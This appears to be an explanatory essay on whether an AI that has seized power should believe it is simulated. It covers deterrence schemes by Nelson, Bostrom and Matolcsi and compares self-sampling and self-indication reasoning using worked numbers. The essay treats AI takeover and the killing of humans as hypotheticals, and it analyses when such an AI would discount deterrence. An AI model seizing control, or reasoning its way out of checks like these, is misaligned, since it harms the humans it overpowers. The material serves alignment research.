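# Would an AI that has seized power think it is simulated? Self-sampling, self-indication and updateless answers

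## The deterrence argument and the example used throughout

Simulation-based deterrence is the hope that an artificial intelligence that has seized control of its world will spare the humans in it because it may be in a computer simulation whose makers reward AIs for sparing humans or punish them for killing. The idea comes from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems with goals that humans can live with, and it applies when that effort has failed. It also belongs to anthropics, the branch of philosophy that studies what one can infer from existing at all, and from existing here and now. An AI that is quite sure it is in base reality, the world that is not itself a simulation, has little reason to try to please simulators. How sure it should be depends on a rule that philosophers still dispute, and one school holds that the AI can decide what to do without assigning a probability to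 being in a simulation.

The usual example of a takeover AI, one with goals unlike ours and nobody left to stop it, is a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It would kill people only because they live on a planet's worth of material it could use, or because they might get in its way. Once it has won, humans have nothing to bargain with inside their own world. But Earth is a tiny part of the reachable universe, all of which would be open to the AI, so even an uncertain reward for leaving Earth alone could be worth more to it than Earth. Most of the argument's appeal comes from this difference in scale.

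### From a promise in 2007 to a scheme with planets

The earliest version that later writers cite is a 2007 message from Rolf Nelson to SL4, a mailing list on far-future technology. Nelson asked his readers to pretend that only two futures were possible. Either someone builds a powerful friendly AI in 2040, or someone accidentally releases a rogue AI that cares only about finishing a certain calculation and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware for it. He then proposed making a loud, public promise, so that a rogue AI that had read the internet would know of it. If the friendly AI arrived, Nelson would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have been built instead, with the same goals and observations, and to run this copy up to the point of destroying mankind. He would shut the copy down if it went ahead, but let it finish its calculation if it rewrote itself to be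 friendly.

The rogue AI of 2040 would then have no reliable way to tell whether it was the original or the copy. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, calls this "indexical uncertainty" and points out a weakness in the method, since the AI may doubt that Nelson will ever have a friendly AI, or that a friendly AI could model it well enough. Nelson himself gave the method a low but non-zero chance of working, and said that success probably depended on the AI's philosophical beliefs about probability.

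Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, anthropic capture, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, he placed it among the methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside boxing the AI in and setting tripwires. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, takes Bostrom's point to be about AIs with modest, easily satisfied goals. Nelson's calculating AI is of this type. It gives up very little by becoming friendly if it still gets to finish its sum, but it loses everything it wants if it is shut down.

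A paperclip maximiser is harder to deter. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that a system with insatiable goals could think it fairly likely that it is in a simulation and still act as though it were not, because the amount it could achieve in base reality makes up for the small chance of being there. No plausible reward from the simulators would compensate it for giving up the whole universe.

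*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, September 2024) reduces the difficulty by having the simulators ask for less. Suppose humanity solves alignment and settles a large part of the universe. It spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail that a young AI, just clever enough to take over, cannot tell the simulation from reality. When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does next. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave the humans unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated, and it loses the reward if it starts investigating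 that question first. An AI that complies receives ten planets in the real universe, to use more or less as it likes as long as it tortures no one, while an uncooperative one can expect at most a server to run on.

These terms let an AI in base reality conquer everything except Earth. A paperclip maximiser that spares Earth therefore loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. Matolcsi calls ten "obviously a made-up number". The successful humans would set the reward and the number of simulations so that even an AI that thought human success unlikely would expect to gain by sparing Earth. He would reduce the reward in proportion to the people killed during the takeover, but would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some humans alive and free. He wrote the post partly in the hope that a future AI will read it as evidence that people in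 a luckier world would do what he describes. He was also replying to Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had argued that schemes of this kind would mostly fail, and the two camps still disagree about whether this one would work.

Habdank's own proposal, Simulation Theology, tries to produce the same belief by a different method. Developers would try to instil in an AI the worldview that an optimiser in base reality runs our universe to get training data from human lives, and would have no reason to keep it running if humanity ended. Nelson and Matolcsi need the AI to come on its own to suspect that it is simulated, from public promises and ordinary reasoning. Their version can work on a competent reasoner only if competent reasoning leads to that suspicion, which is why the philosophy matters.

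### Which world is actual, and where one is in it

Someone who wakes in a hospital with no memory may know everything about the building, including how many beds it has, and still not know which bed she is in. Philosophers call her degree of belief that she is in a particular bed a self-locating credence. Such a credence is about who, where or when one is, which a complete description of the world would not settle. If she instead doesn't know whether the hospital has ten beds or a hundred, she is uncertain about what the world is like.

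Someone who wonders whether they are simulated may be unsure only of their place in the world, or also of what the world is like. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) deals with pairs of AI agents that play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agents know that a computer simulates their encounter. An agent that wonders whether it is the simulated one is asking only about its position, since it already knows what the whole arrangement looks like. The paper contrasts these agents with people, who would have to revise their picture of the world as well as their place in it if they discovered that they lived in a simulation.

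A takeover AI is closer to the human case. If it learned that it was in one of Matolcsi's simulations, it would also learn that somewhere humans had solved alignment, kept their promises and built the machine it was running on. Its question about where it is therefore also involves a question about what happened in history, and the rules for reasoning about the two together are disputed.

The standard starting point is the simulation argument in Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom argued that at least one of three propositions is true, though the argument does not establish which: humanity will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage of technology, civilisations at that stage hardly ever run many simulations of their own evolutionary history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

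What links the third proposition to the other two is a step from counting to believing. If the first two are false, then simulated observers vastly outnumber flesh-and-blood ones, and Bostrom concludes that one's credence in being simulated should be "close to unity". Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, writes out the general principle behind this, which Bostrom calls a bland principle of indifference:

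Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Here SIM is the hypothesis that one is in a simulation, f_sim is the fraction of observers in one's situation who are in simulations, and Cr is one's degree of belief. If a person knows that 90 of every 100 observers in her situation are simulated, and has no other clue about whether she is, she should be 90 per cent confident that she is simulated. Some philosophers reject the step from the fraction to the degree of belief even in this cautious form.

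The principle only helps an agent that knows the fraction. Usually an agent has several candidate worlds in mind, each with its own fraction, and has to average over them. People disagree about whether a world should get more weight because it contains more observers like oneself. Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* gives a case where this matters. A fair coin decides whether a simulator comes into existence, and if it does, it produces a vast number of simulations. Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at about 50 per cent, provided that one rejects the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours worlds with more observers in one's situation. The number of simulations then matters only because it makes it nearly certain that we are simulated if the simulator exists. Someone who accepts the rule would put the probability close to one, even while agreeing about the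 coin and the number of simulations.

A large number of simulations therefore does not imply a high probability of being in one without some further assumption. Thomas (2021) makes a related point in *Simulation Expectation*. He thinks we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, but he rejects what he regards as a common line of thought, that finding many simulations being run, or running them ourselves, must raise the odds.

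### One example with fixed numbers

We can compare the rules by applying each one to a simplified version of Matolcsi's scheme. Exactly one of two worlds is actual. In the success world, humans align their AI and later simulate takeovers. In the failure world, a real AI takes over and nobody simulates anything. Every takeover AI in either world has the same evidence, so none can tell which world it is in.

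| | Success world | Failure world |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | p = 0.001 | 1 − p = 0.999 |
| Takeover AIs | N = 1,000, all simulated | 1, real |
| What an AI gets by sparing its humans | a gain of R = 10 planets | a loss of c = 1 planet |

A world's prior is its probability before the AI takes its own existence and situation into account. The figure of 0.001 is the probability that humans succeed and then carry out the scheme. It is an illustration, and Matolcsi would put the chance of success much higher. The loss of one planet is also his simplest case, since he grants that an AI might lose more from a delay in building up its industry than from losing Earth itself. If all thousand simulated AIs behave well, the humans of the success world owe them 10,000 planets.

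The example leaves out simulators with other purposes. Matolcsi lists such simulators among the reasons his hope could fail, because an AI that can think of too many of them may have no idea what any of them wants. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson for a related worry, that people who suspect they are in a simulation have some reason to care less about others and try harder to be entertaining. The two-world example favors the deterrence argument by assuming that an AI in a simulation knows what the simulators will reward.

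The indifference principle matters little in this example. In the success world every takeover AI is simulated, so the fraction is 1. In the failure world the only takeover AI is real, so the fraction is 0. An AI that knew which world was actual would therefore know whether it was simulated. In the success world, the principle would only spread its credence evenly over the thousand simulated AIs, which makes no difference to what it should do. The AI's credence that it is in a simulation therefore equals its credence that the success world is actual, and the disagreement is entirely about whether N may affect that credence. The failure world starts out 999 times as probable as the success world, but the expected number of simulated takeover AIs, pN = 1, is almost the same as the expected number of real ones, 0.999.

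What the AI should do depends on its decision theory as well as its credence. The two standard theories are causal and evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent should pick the act whose own effects it expects to be best. A takeover AI that follows this theory counts the planets its own decision wins or loses, and treats what other AIs do as beyond its influence. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the act it would most like to learn it had chosen, so it also counts whatever the act is evidence for. For example, some decision theorists argue for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a sufficiently similar opponent, because cooperating is evidence that the opponent will too. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* builds on this idea.

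Let q be an AI's credence that it is in a simulation. If the AI follows causal decision theory and values all planets equally, sparing the humans gains it qR planets on average and loses it (1 − q)c, so it should spare them if q is greater than c/(R + c). With the numbers above, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The prior probability of the success world is about one-ninetieth of the threshold.

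## Self-sampling: the number of simulations may not matter

The takeover AI in the example starts with a prior of 0.001 that it is in the success world. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), its credence can stay at 0.001 whether the humans of that world run one simulation or a million. An observer who follows SSA gives each world the probability it had before she considered her own existence. Within each world, she then reasons as if she were randomly selected from her reference class, the set of observers she counts herself among. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) states the rule in much this way. The number of simulations doesn't affect the prior, so it can change the AI's credence only through the random selection, and whether it does depends on who else is in the reference class.

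Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) defends the random pick with an example. A hundred prisoners are in separate cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red. If every prisoner bets that their own cell is blue, ninety of them win. If they all share a confidence in blue other than 90 per cent, a bookmaker can offer them bets that are certain to cost the group money. It doesn't matter how the prisoners came to be in their cells, as long as they know nothing that would reveal their own cell's colour.

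Bostrom also thinks cosmologists rely on something like SSA without saying so. In a big enough universe, for every possible measurement, random fluctuations will produce a deluded observer somewhere who makes it. So even a theory that puts the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin predicts that somebody will measure 2.7, the value we find. Cosmologists reject the theory anyway. Bostrom thinks this is because only a tiny fraction of observers would measure 2.7 if the theory were true, so it would be very surprising for us to be among them.

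### Sleeping Beauty and the halfer answer

These cases support the random pick, but they leave open whether one should consider a world more probable because it contains more observers like oneself. The usual argument for doing so comes from a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters tell Beauty their plan and put her to sleep. They will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. The awakenings feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

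"Halfers" say 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, whichever way the coin fell, so waking tells her nothing about the coin. If it landed tails, she has no reason to think that today is one day rather than the other, so she splits that half of her credence evenly:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 1/4 |

"Thirders" give each of the three possible awakenings the same credence, which leaves heads with only 1/3.

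Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, supports the halfers with an analogy to fishing with a coarse net. If the net can't hold anything shorter than six inches, a catch of long fish is no evidence that the lake has no short ones. Similarly, Beauty can only observe a day on which she is awake. There is at least one such day whether the coin lands heads or tails, so "I am awake today" had a probability of 1 either way and can't favour either hypothesis. Bradley is arguing against people who think that waking is straightforward new evidence for tails, and he does not try to answer every argument for 1/3.

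The AI's case has the same structure. Tails corresponds to the success world, with a thousand awakenings instead of two, and heads to the failure world, with its single real AI. Both worlds contain at least one takeover AI with exactly these observations, so an AI that makes them has learned nothing that could change its prior.

The argument is somewhat weaker for the AI than for Beauty, because she existed on Sunday and could predict that she would wake, while the AI did not exist beforehand. Its position is closer to that of the people in Incubator, another of Bostrom's thought experiments, in which a machine tosses a coin and creates either one person or a hundred. Bostrom still thinks that each person should start with a credence of 1/2 in each outcome, but this requires them to treat their own existence as given in every world that contains somebody in their position. People who think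 they might easily not have existed will see no reason to do that. Supporters of the self-indication assumption reject SSA on this point, and Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority?* that self-indication is the better rule.

### The AI's credence, and how it moves

Let f_S be the fraction of the reference class in the success world that is in the AI's situation, and f_F the same fraction in the failure world. Bayes' theorem then gives:

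credence in being simulated = p·f_S / [p·f_S + (1 − p)·f_F]

Suppose first that the class contains only takeover AIs in exactly this situation. In the success world, all N members of the class are in this situation, so f_S = 1. In the failure world, the only member is too, so f_F = 1. The fractions cancel, and the credence is p = 0.001 for any N of at least one.

A million simulations therefore do no more to worry the AI than a single one. *Anthropic Bias* contains the general result behind this. If your class consists of exactly those who might share your evidence, then a hypothesis gains nothing from making such people numerous, once it makes it likely that at least one exists. On this view, humans who want to deter a takeover AI would waste their money on extra simulations. They would do better to make it more likely that they succeed and then keep the promise, because that raises p. (The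 result also depends on only one of the two worlds being actual. If both existed, most takeover AIs would be simulated, and an AI that followed SSA would be nearly certain that it was one of them.)

Now suppose that the class includes every observer who ever lives. Call the total M_S in the success world and M_F in the failure world. The formula becomes:

credence in being simulated = p(N/M_S) / [p(N/M_S) + (1 − p)/M_F]

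If history more or less ends with the takeover, M_F is about 10^11, a round figure for all the humans who have lived so far. For a civilisation that survives and spreads, M_S could be 10^16. With these figures and N = 1,000, one observer in 10^13 is a takeover AI in the success world, against one in 10^11 in the failure world. Being a takeover AI is then a hundred times less likely in the success world, and the credence falls to about 0.00001.

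The number of simulations matters again here, because each additional simulated AI makes the AI's situation less rare in the success world:

| Reference class | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only takeover AIs in this situation | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All observers, with M_S = 10^16 and M_F = 10^11 | about 0.00001 | about 0.01 |
| All observers, with M_S equal to M_F | about 0.5 | about 0.999 |

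In the middle row, M_S stays fixed as N grows. If each simulation also contained ten billion simulated people who counted as observers, a million simulations would double M_S, and the credence would be closer to 0.005 than to 0.01.

Beauty's answer also depends on her reference class, so a follower of SSA need not be a halfer. Bostrom gets 1/2 if her class contains only the awakenings she can't tell apart. He gets 2/5 in a version where she is the only person who ever exists and her class includes every stage of the experiment. If her class also includes a very large number of outsiders, and that number doesn't depend on the coin, he gets close to 1/3.

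### The Doomsday argument

With a wide class, SSA also leads to the notorious conclusion that humanity is likely to go extinct sooner than we would otherwise think. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, gives an example. Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and you optimistically give the smaller total a probability of only 5 per cent. On Bostrom's figures, about 60 billion people have lived before you. If you are a random pick from all humans, you are a thousand times more likely to have exactly your place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. Taking this into account raises the probability of the smaller total from 5 per cent to 98 per cent.

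Critics of SSA object that we shouldn't be able to learn so much about nuclear war or asteroids by counting our predecessors. Bradley accepts this inference. In his simplified version, there are either one or two people, in separate cubicles, and you discover that you are person 1. You were certain to be person 1 if there was only one person, but you might have been person 2 if there were two. By the ordinary rules of evidence, the discovery therefore favours the smaller population, as long as there was some chance, however small, that you would be person 2.

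Bostrom is less committed. He thinks the easy refutations all fail, but that nobody has to accept the conclusion, because it requires a reference class that includes people of the far future whose minds and concerns may be very unlike ours. Someone who leaves those people out of the class can follow SSA and remain optimistic.

The same reasoning lowers the AI's credence in the wide-class calculation. The success world has a hundred thousand times as many observers, nearly all of whom are not takeover AIs, so its probability falls by that factor. The thousand simulated AIs raise it by a factor of a thousand, which leaves the success world a hundred times less probable than it was at the start. An AI that accepts Bradley's conclusion and applies it to a class this wide will therefore be even surer that it is in base reality. If it avoids the Doomsday argument by including only takeover AIs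 in its class, its credence returns to 0.001, still far below the 9 per cent threshold.

### Coins that nobody has tossed yet

Suppose the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. In the halfer's table, Monday with heads has a credence of 1/2 and Monday with tails has 1/4, so she should now be 2/3 confident of heads. In Bostrom's version of the story, the experimenters don't toss the coin until Monday night, so Beauty is 2/3 confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads.

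In one of Bostrom's more extreme cases, Quantum Joe is alone in the universe and builds a device that outputs a random digit. If the digit is anything but zero, a second machine will make ten thousand clones of him. The physical chance of a zero is one in ten, but under SSA with a wide reference class, Joe should be about 99.9 per cent confident of a zero, since otherwise he would be a very untypical observer. In another case, Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and Adam wants food without having to hunt. They firmly resolve to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The ordinary odds of such a deer are one in ten thousand, yet by the same reasoning Adam can expect one to appear.

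Bostrom replies that Adam would be reasonable but wrong. If Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. An onlooker from outside the reference class, who knew about the resolution, would still put the odds at one in ten thousand. Adam's resolution is evidence for him that a deer is coming, much as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. SSA misleads him because he is one of the first two people out of billions. Any rule of probability will mislead somebody in a very unusual position, such as the ten prisoners in the red cells.

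Bostrom has a separate answer for Joe. According to a widely held principle, if you know the objective chance of an event, your credence should match it, unless you have certain kinds of extra information, such as the result itself. He argues that Joe's knowledge of his own place among observers also counts as such information, because objective chances leave out facts about who one is.

These replies show that SSA does not imply magic, but Adam and Joe still have their strange beliefs, and Bostrom himself calls the results "deeply counterintuitive". In *Anthropic Bias* he avoids them by letting the reference class change from one moment to the next. A person who has learned that she came first need not be in the same reference class as people who know they came later.

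A takeover AI is better placed than Adam to try the trick, because it controls how many minds its world will ever contain. Suppose it uses the wide class and resolves that, if its world is real, it will fill the universe with 10^20 conscious minds. M_F then rises from 10^11 to 10^20, and the AI's credence that it is simulated rises from 0.00001 to more than 0.999, though nothing about the simulators has changed. (The simulated AIs make the same resolution but have no universe to fill, so M_S stays roughly the same.) An AI that plans to build only unconscious factories gets no such increase. Bostrom could say again that the plan is evidence and not a cause, but humans could hardly rely on a deterrent that depended on the AI's plans for populating space. The resolution makes no difference if the class contains only takeover AIs.

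### Who belongs in the class

SSA doesn't specify who belongs in the reference class. Bostrom excludes rocks and plants, which can't wonder which observer they are. His borderline cases include chimpanzees, people who have never heard of this kind of reasoning, and superintelligent computers. So even for SSA's best-known defender, it is an open question whether a takeover AI should put itself in the same reference class as the humans it has overpowered.

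Bostrom rejects the narrowest reference class, which contains only observers you can't tell apart from yourself, though it might seem the least arbitrary choice. Suppose you are one of three people in three rooms, and two theories about them are equally probable. On the first, two people have black beards and one has a white beard, and on the second it is the reverse. Learning that your own beard is black ought to raise your credence in the first theory to 2/3. But if your class contains only black-bearded people, everyone in it shares your evidence whichever theory is true, so your credence stays at 1/2. For the same reason, cosmologists who used this class could never reject the 3.1 kelvin theory.

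The narrowest class also has trouble with trivial details. Bradley discusses a variant of Sleeping Beauty by the philosopher Mike Titelbaum, in which Beauty sees a coloured paper each time she wakes. If she wakes twice, she sees red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. If she wakes once, the colour is random. Suppose she sees red. She was certain to see red at some point if the coin landed tails, but only 50 per cent likely to if it landed heads, so her credence in heads should apparently drop to 1/3. Seeing blue would have had the same effect. *A challenge for halfers* argues more generally that it is "absurdly irrational" for Beauty to stay at 1/2 when she knows that opening her eyes will justify a lower credence, whatever she sees.

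Real AIs would notice many such details. Suppose each takeover AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing a particular pattern of noise in its sensors. A group of a thousand AIs is then almost a thousand times as likely as a single AI to include one that sees it. If the reference class includes only AIs with exactly the same evidence, including the noise, then the number of simulations does matter, and an AI that sees the pattern should put its credence in being simulated at about one half.

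Bradley answers that this reasoning uses the wrong evidence. Beauty has learned that she sees red now, when she might have been seeing blue, and not just that somebody sees red at some point. The probability that she sees red now is 1/2 however the coin landed. Bradley also objects that the same reasoning would make any observation, even of rain, count as evidence for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, because on that interpretation every possible outcome happens on some branch of the universe. The AI can adopt Bradley's answer by putting all takeover AIs in its class, whatever noise they see. On average, one in a billion of them sees the pattern in either world, so the credence goes back to 0.001. This class is also wider than the one Bostrom rejects.

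Bostrom doubts that further argument will ever single out one correct reference class. He compares choosing a class to choosing a prior probability, about which reasonable people can differ within limits. He proposes that an anthropic conclusion is scientifically solid to the extent that it holds for every class a reasonable person might use. The conclusion that we are not deluded products of a random fluctuation passes this test easily, but the Doomsday argument does not. The AI's credence also does badly, because with p = 0.001 and a thousand simulations it ranges from 0.00001 to about one half in the table above, depending on who is in the class and how many of them each world contains. An AI that counts only takeover AIs can defend ignoring the number of simulations, but it has no argument that would oblige an AI with a wider class to do the same.

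## Self-indication: more simulations, more confidence

The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the number of simulations count directly, and it needs no reference class. An observer who follows SIA multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of observers there who are in exactly her situation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. She then divides each world's share evenly among those observers. Carlsmith writes the rule in roughly this form, where n(W) is the number of observers in her situation in world W:

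credence in W = prior(W) × n(W) / [the sum of prior × n over all possible worlds]

With N takeover AIs in the success world and one in the failure world, the AI's credence is:

credence in being simulated = pN / (pN + 1 − p)

With a thousand simulations this is 1/1.999, or about one half:

| Simulations (N) | SSA, only takeover AIs in the class | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
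| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A hundred simulations are just enough to raise the AI's credence that it is simulated above 1/11, the point at which sparing the humans becomes the better choice under causal decision theory. Humans who expect to deal with an AI that uses self-indication can make up for low odds of success by promising more simulations.

### Existing as evidence

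The simplest defence of SIA is that it is ordinary updating on one's own existence, which people usually forget to count as evidence. If a factory makes a million jars, any particular possible jar is more likely to be among them than if it makes ten. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* applies this reasoning to observers. I am one particular possible observer, so my existence is more likely if the world contains more observers like me. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a story in which God creates people by pulling them from a hat full of possible people. The more people God creates, the more likely you are to be one of them.

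One commenter on that essay objected that this treats us as a random draw from a stock of immaterial souls, a large claim to make with no evidence. Carlsmith also finds the hat metaphysically suspicious. It works especially badly if it holds infinitely many people, because your chance of being picked in any finite number of draws is then zero. He doesn't rest his case on the hat, and prefers to compare what the two rules imply about particular cases.

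Sleeping Beauty is the most important of these. SIA makes her a thirder, since Carlsmith counts observers at a moment and tails gives her an extra awakening. He supports this answer with an argument from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Suppose that the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but that if it landed heads, they ring a bell an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. When she wakes, she should give each of the four combinations of coin and day a credence of 1/4. If an hour passes and no bell rings, she can rule out Tuesday with heads. That leaves three equal possibilities:

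| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The original puzzle differs only in that, after heads, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday. Dorr thinks this can't matter to someone who already knows that it isn't Tuesday with heads, but a halfer has to say that it does. The thirder also avoids the halfer's trouble with coins that nobody has tossed yet, because a thirder Beauty's credence in heads rises to 1/2 if the experimenters tell her that it is Monday.

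We can try the same thing on the takeover AI. Suppose that in the failure world somebody starts a thousand AIs with the same evidence and switches off all but one of them after a minute, while in the success world all thousand keep running. During that minute, an AI has no reason to change its credence of 0.001 that it is simulated. If it is still running afterwards, that credence should rise to about 0.50, because it was certain to survive in the success world but had only one chance in a thousand in the failure world.

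Under SIA the answer is 0.50 whether or not the 999 doomed AIs ever ran. Under SSA it is 0.50 if they ran for a minute (and the AI still counts them in its class), but 0.001 if nobody ever started them. Carlsmith, who discusses a similar case with people in coloured jackets, doubts that killing someone rather than never creating them could make so much difference to the evidence. A halfer can reply that an AI that was running was in danger of being switched off, whereas nobody is ever in danger of not being created. Whether this reply works depends on whether "I might not have existed" describes a real possibility, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

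SIA also defeats the Doomsday argument. Suppose one theory predicts a thousand people and another predicts a hundred, and you find that you are among the first hundred. The larger population makes it ten times as likely that you exist and a tenth as likely that you come so early, so the two effects cancel. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that no other view can avoid the Doomsday argument, because anyone who denies that a larger population makes their own existence more likely has nothing to offset the evidence of being early. In one of its examples, a device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and otherwise humanity will have a long future with many people. The paper argues that without SIA, we should expect the number to be 47.

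A follower of SSA can avoid such conclusions by leaving future people out of the reference class. The paper regards this convenient exclusion as a way of ignoring plain evidence. SIA needs no such adjustment. Under SIA, a takeover AI can't change its credence by resolving to fill the universe with 10^20 other minds, because none of them would be in its situation.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

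The best-known objection to SIA comes from another of Bostrom's examples. Physicists have two theories of the cosmos that fit the evidence equally well. In Carlsmith's version, one implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true. If the experiment then favours the smaller universe by a thousand to one, she still offers to bet on the larger one, and when she loses, she mortgages her house to bet on it again.

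Many philosophers think this refutes SIA. The takeover AI is in a similar position. With a million simulations, it is 99.9 per cent sure that humans succeeded in aligning their AI, although it put the odds at 999 to 1 against before considering its own existence. Nothing it has seen in its surroundings is evidence that they succeeded.

Carlsmith agrees that this is a bad result, but he calls it "a bullet that we should consider biting", partly because SSA can be just as presumptuous. Suppose Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and people elsewhere can tell they are not at the centre. Two theories differ on the sphere's size. Both imply the same number of people in our situation, so under SIA we should wait for the experiment. But under SSA with a wide reference class, we should bet heavily on the smaller sphere, because people at the centre make up a larger share of its population.

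He also points out that the philosopher reasons exactly as a thirder does. If tails means a trillion awakenings instead of two, a thirder must be almost certain of tails, and it is hard to find a number of awakenings at which the argument from the bell fails. The comparison seems right, but someone who finds the philosopher's reasoning absurd enough may conclude that the argument from the bell was flawed too.

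Carlsmith adds that nobody should be certain of SIA. To be deterred, though, the AI only has to take SIA fairly seriously. Suppose it gives SIA a 20 per cent chance of being the right rule, gives the rest to SSA with the narrow class of takeover AIs only, and takes a weighted average of their answers. Its credence that it is simulated is then 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.10, which is still above the threshold. (Carlsmith warns that averaging may be a naive way to handle this sort of uncertainty.) With a million simulations, a 10 per cent chance that SIA is right would be enough.

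### A small chance of a vast number

So far the AI has known how many simulations the success world contains. If it doesn't know, it should replace pN in the formula with E, the expected number of simulated AIs, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its prior probability:

credence in being simulated = E / (E + 1 − p)

In the running example, E is 1. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the successful humans run 10^15 simulations instead of a thousand would add 1,000 to E and raise the AI's credence that it is simulated from 0.50 to 0.999. Almost all of that credence would go to a possibility that the AI would have dismissed before considering its own existence.

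Carlsmith compares this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger promises his victim a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth handing over a wallet. Just as the mugger can always name a bigger reward, someone arguing with a follower of SIA can always name a bigger number of observers. Carlsmith's examples include a universe that consists entirely of a civilisation obsessed with repeatedly simulating your present experience.

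E can be infinite. Suppose the simulators run two simulations with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to E, and there are infinitely many possibilities. The probabilities add up to one, but the rule can no longer rescale the results because their total is infinite.

A universe with infinitely many observers in your situation causes the same problem in a single step. If it has any prior probability above zero, SIA shifts all of your credence to such universes but gives no way to choose among them. Carlsmith imagines that God tosses a coin and creates an endless line of people. If it lands heads, one person in every million gets a red jacket and the rest get blue ones. If it lands tails, everyone gets a red one. Your red jacket looks like excellent evidence for tails, but the formula gives no answer because infinitely many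 people are in your situation either way.

Comparing the density of such people in space, instead of their number, would make the answer depend on where they are, so moving them could change it without changing anyone's evidence. SSA has trouble here too, because the fraction of the reference class in one's situation becomes infinity divided by infinity. Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that expected-utility theory and population ethics also have problems in infinite worlds, yet people still find them useful. That may be a good reason to keep using SIA for finite problems, but it gives little help to a takeover AI whose universe might contain infinitely many simulated AIs and infinitely many real ones. Carlsmith says he is quite unsure what SIA implies about the real world.

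### The Great Filter and the simulators

Other writers have been more willing to apply SIA to the real world. We see no sign of any civilisation that has spread through space, and the Great Filter is the name for whatever makes it so rare for a star to produce one. Katja Grace, whose work Carlsmith draws on heavily, argued that SIA makes it likely that most of the filter lies ahead of us. If many civilisations reach our stage, there are many observers in our position, which SIA favours. Since we see none that have spread, nearly all must fail later.

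Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, replies that this argument overlooks simulations. Suppose a civilisation spread across galaxies would simulate, per galaxy, a trillion times as many observers in our apparent situation as there would be if young civilisations were common and always failed. Other things being equal, SIA then favours the hypothesis that such a civilisation exists by a trillion to one. Xu concludes that we are probably in a simulation run by an intergalactic human civilisation, and that we can learn little from SIA about how often unsimulated civilisations fail at our stage.

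Xu doesn't endorse SIA, and only argues that people who already use it to predict our doom must, to be consistent, accept its further implications. Carlsmith thinks Xu doesn't follow those implications far enough, because stranger hypotheses would supply even more observers like us. For a takeover AI, SIA favours worlds where somebody gained the resources to run huge numbers of simulations, which the deterrence scheme needs, but it doesn't favour simulators who reward mercy over any others.

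### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas argues, without assuming SIA, that we are probably simulated. His premise is that, supposing we are real, the expected ratio of simulated to real people among those who live on something like twenty-first-century Earth is high. This ratio can be high even if there are probably no simulations. If there is a 90 per cent chance of none and a 10 per cent chance of a hundred simulated people for each real one, the expected ratio is 10.

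From this, he proves that the odds of being simulated are at least ten to one. In his example there are three possibilities to compare:

| Possibility | Relative probability |
|---|---|
| I am real and there are no simulations | 9 |
| I am real and there are simulations | 1 |
| I am simulated | at least 100 |

The 9 and the 1 come from the premise, and the 100 comes from the indifference principle, since a world with simulations has a hundred simulated people for every real one. Thomas assumes that the number of people is finite and that the rest of one's evidence has little bearing on whether one is simulated.

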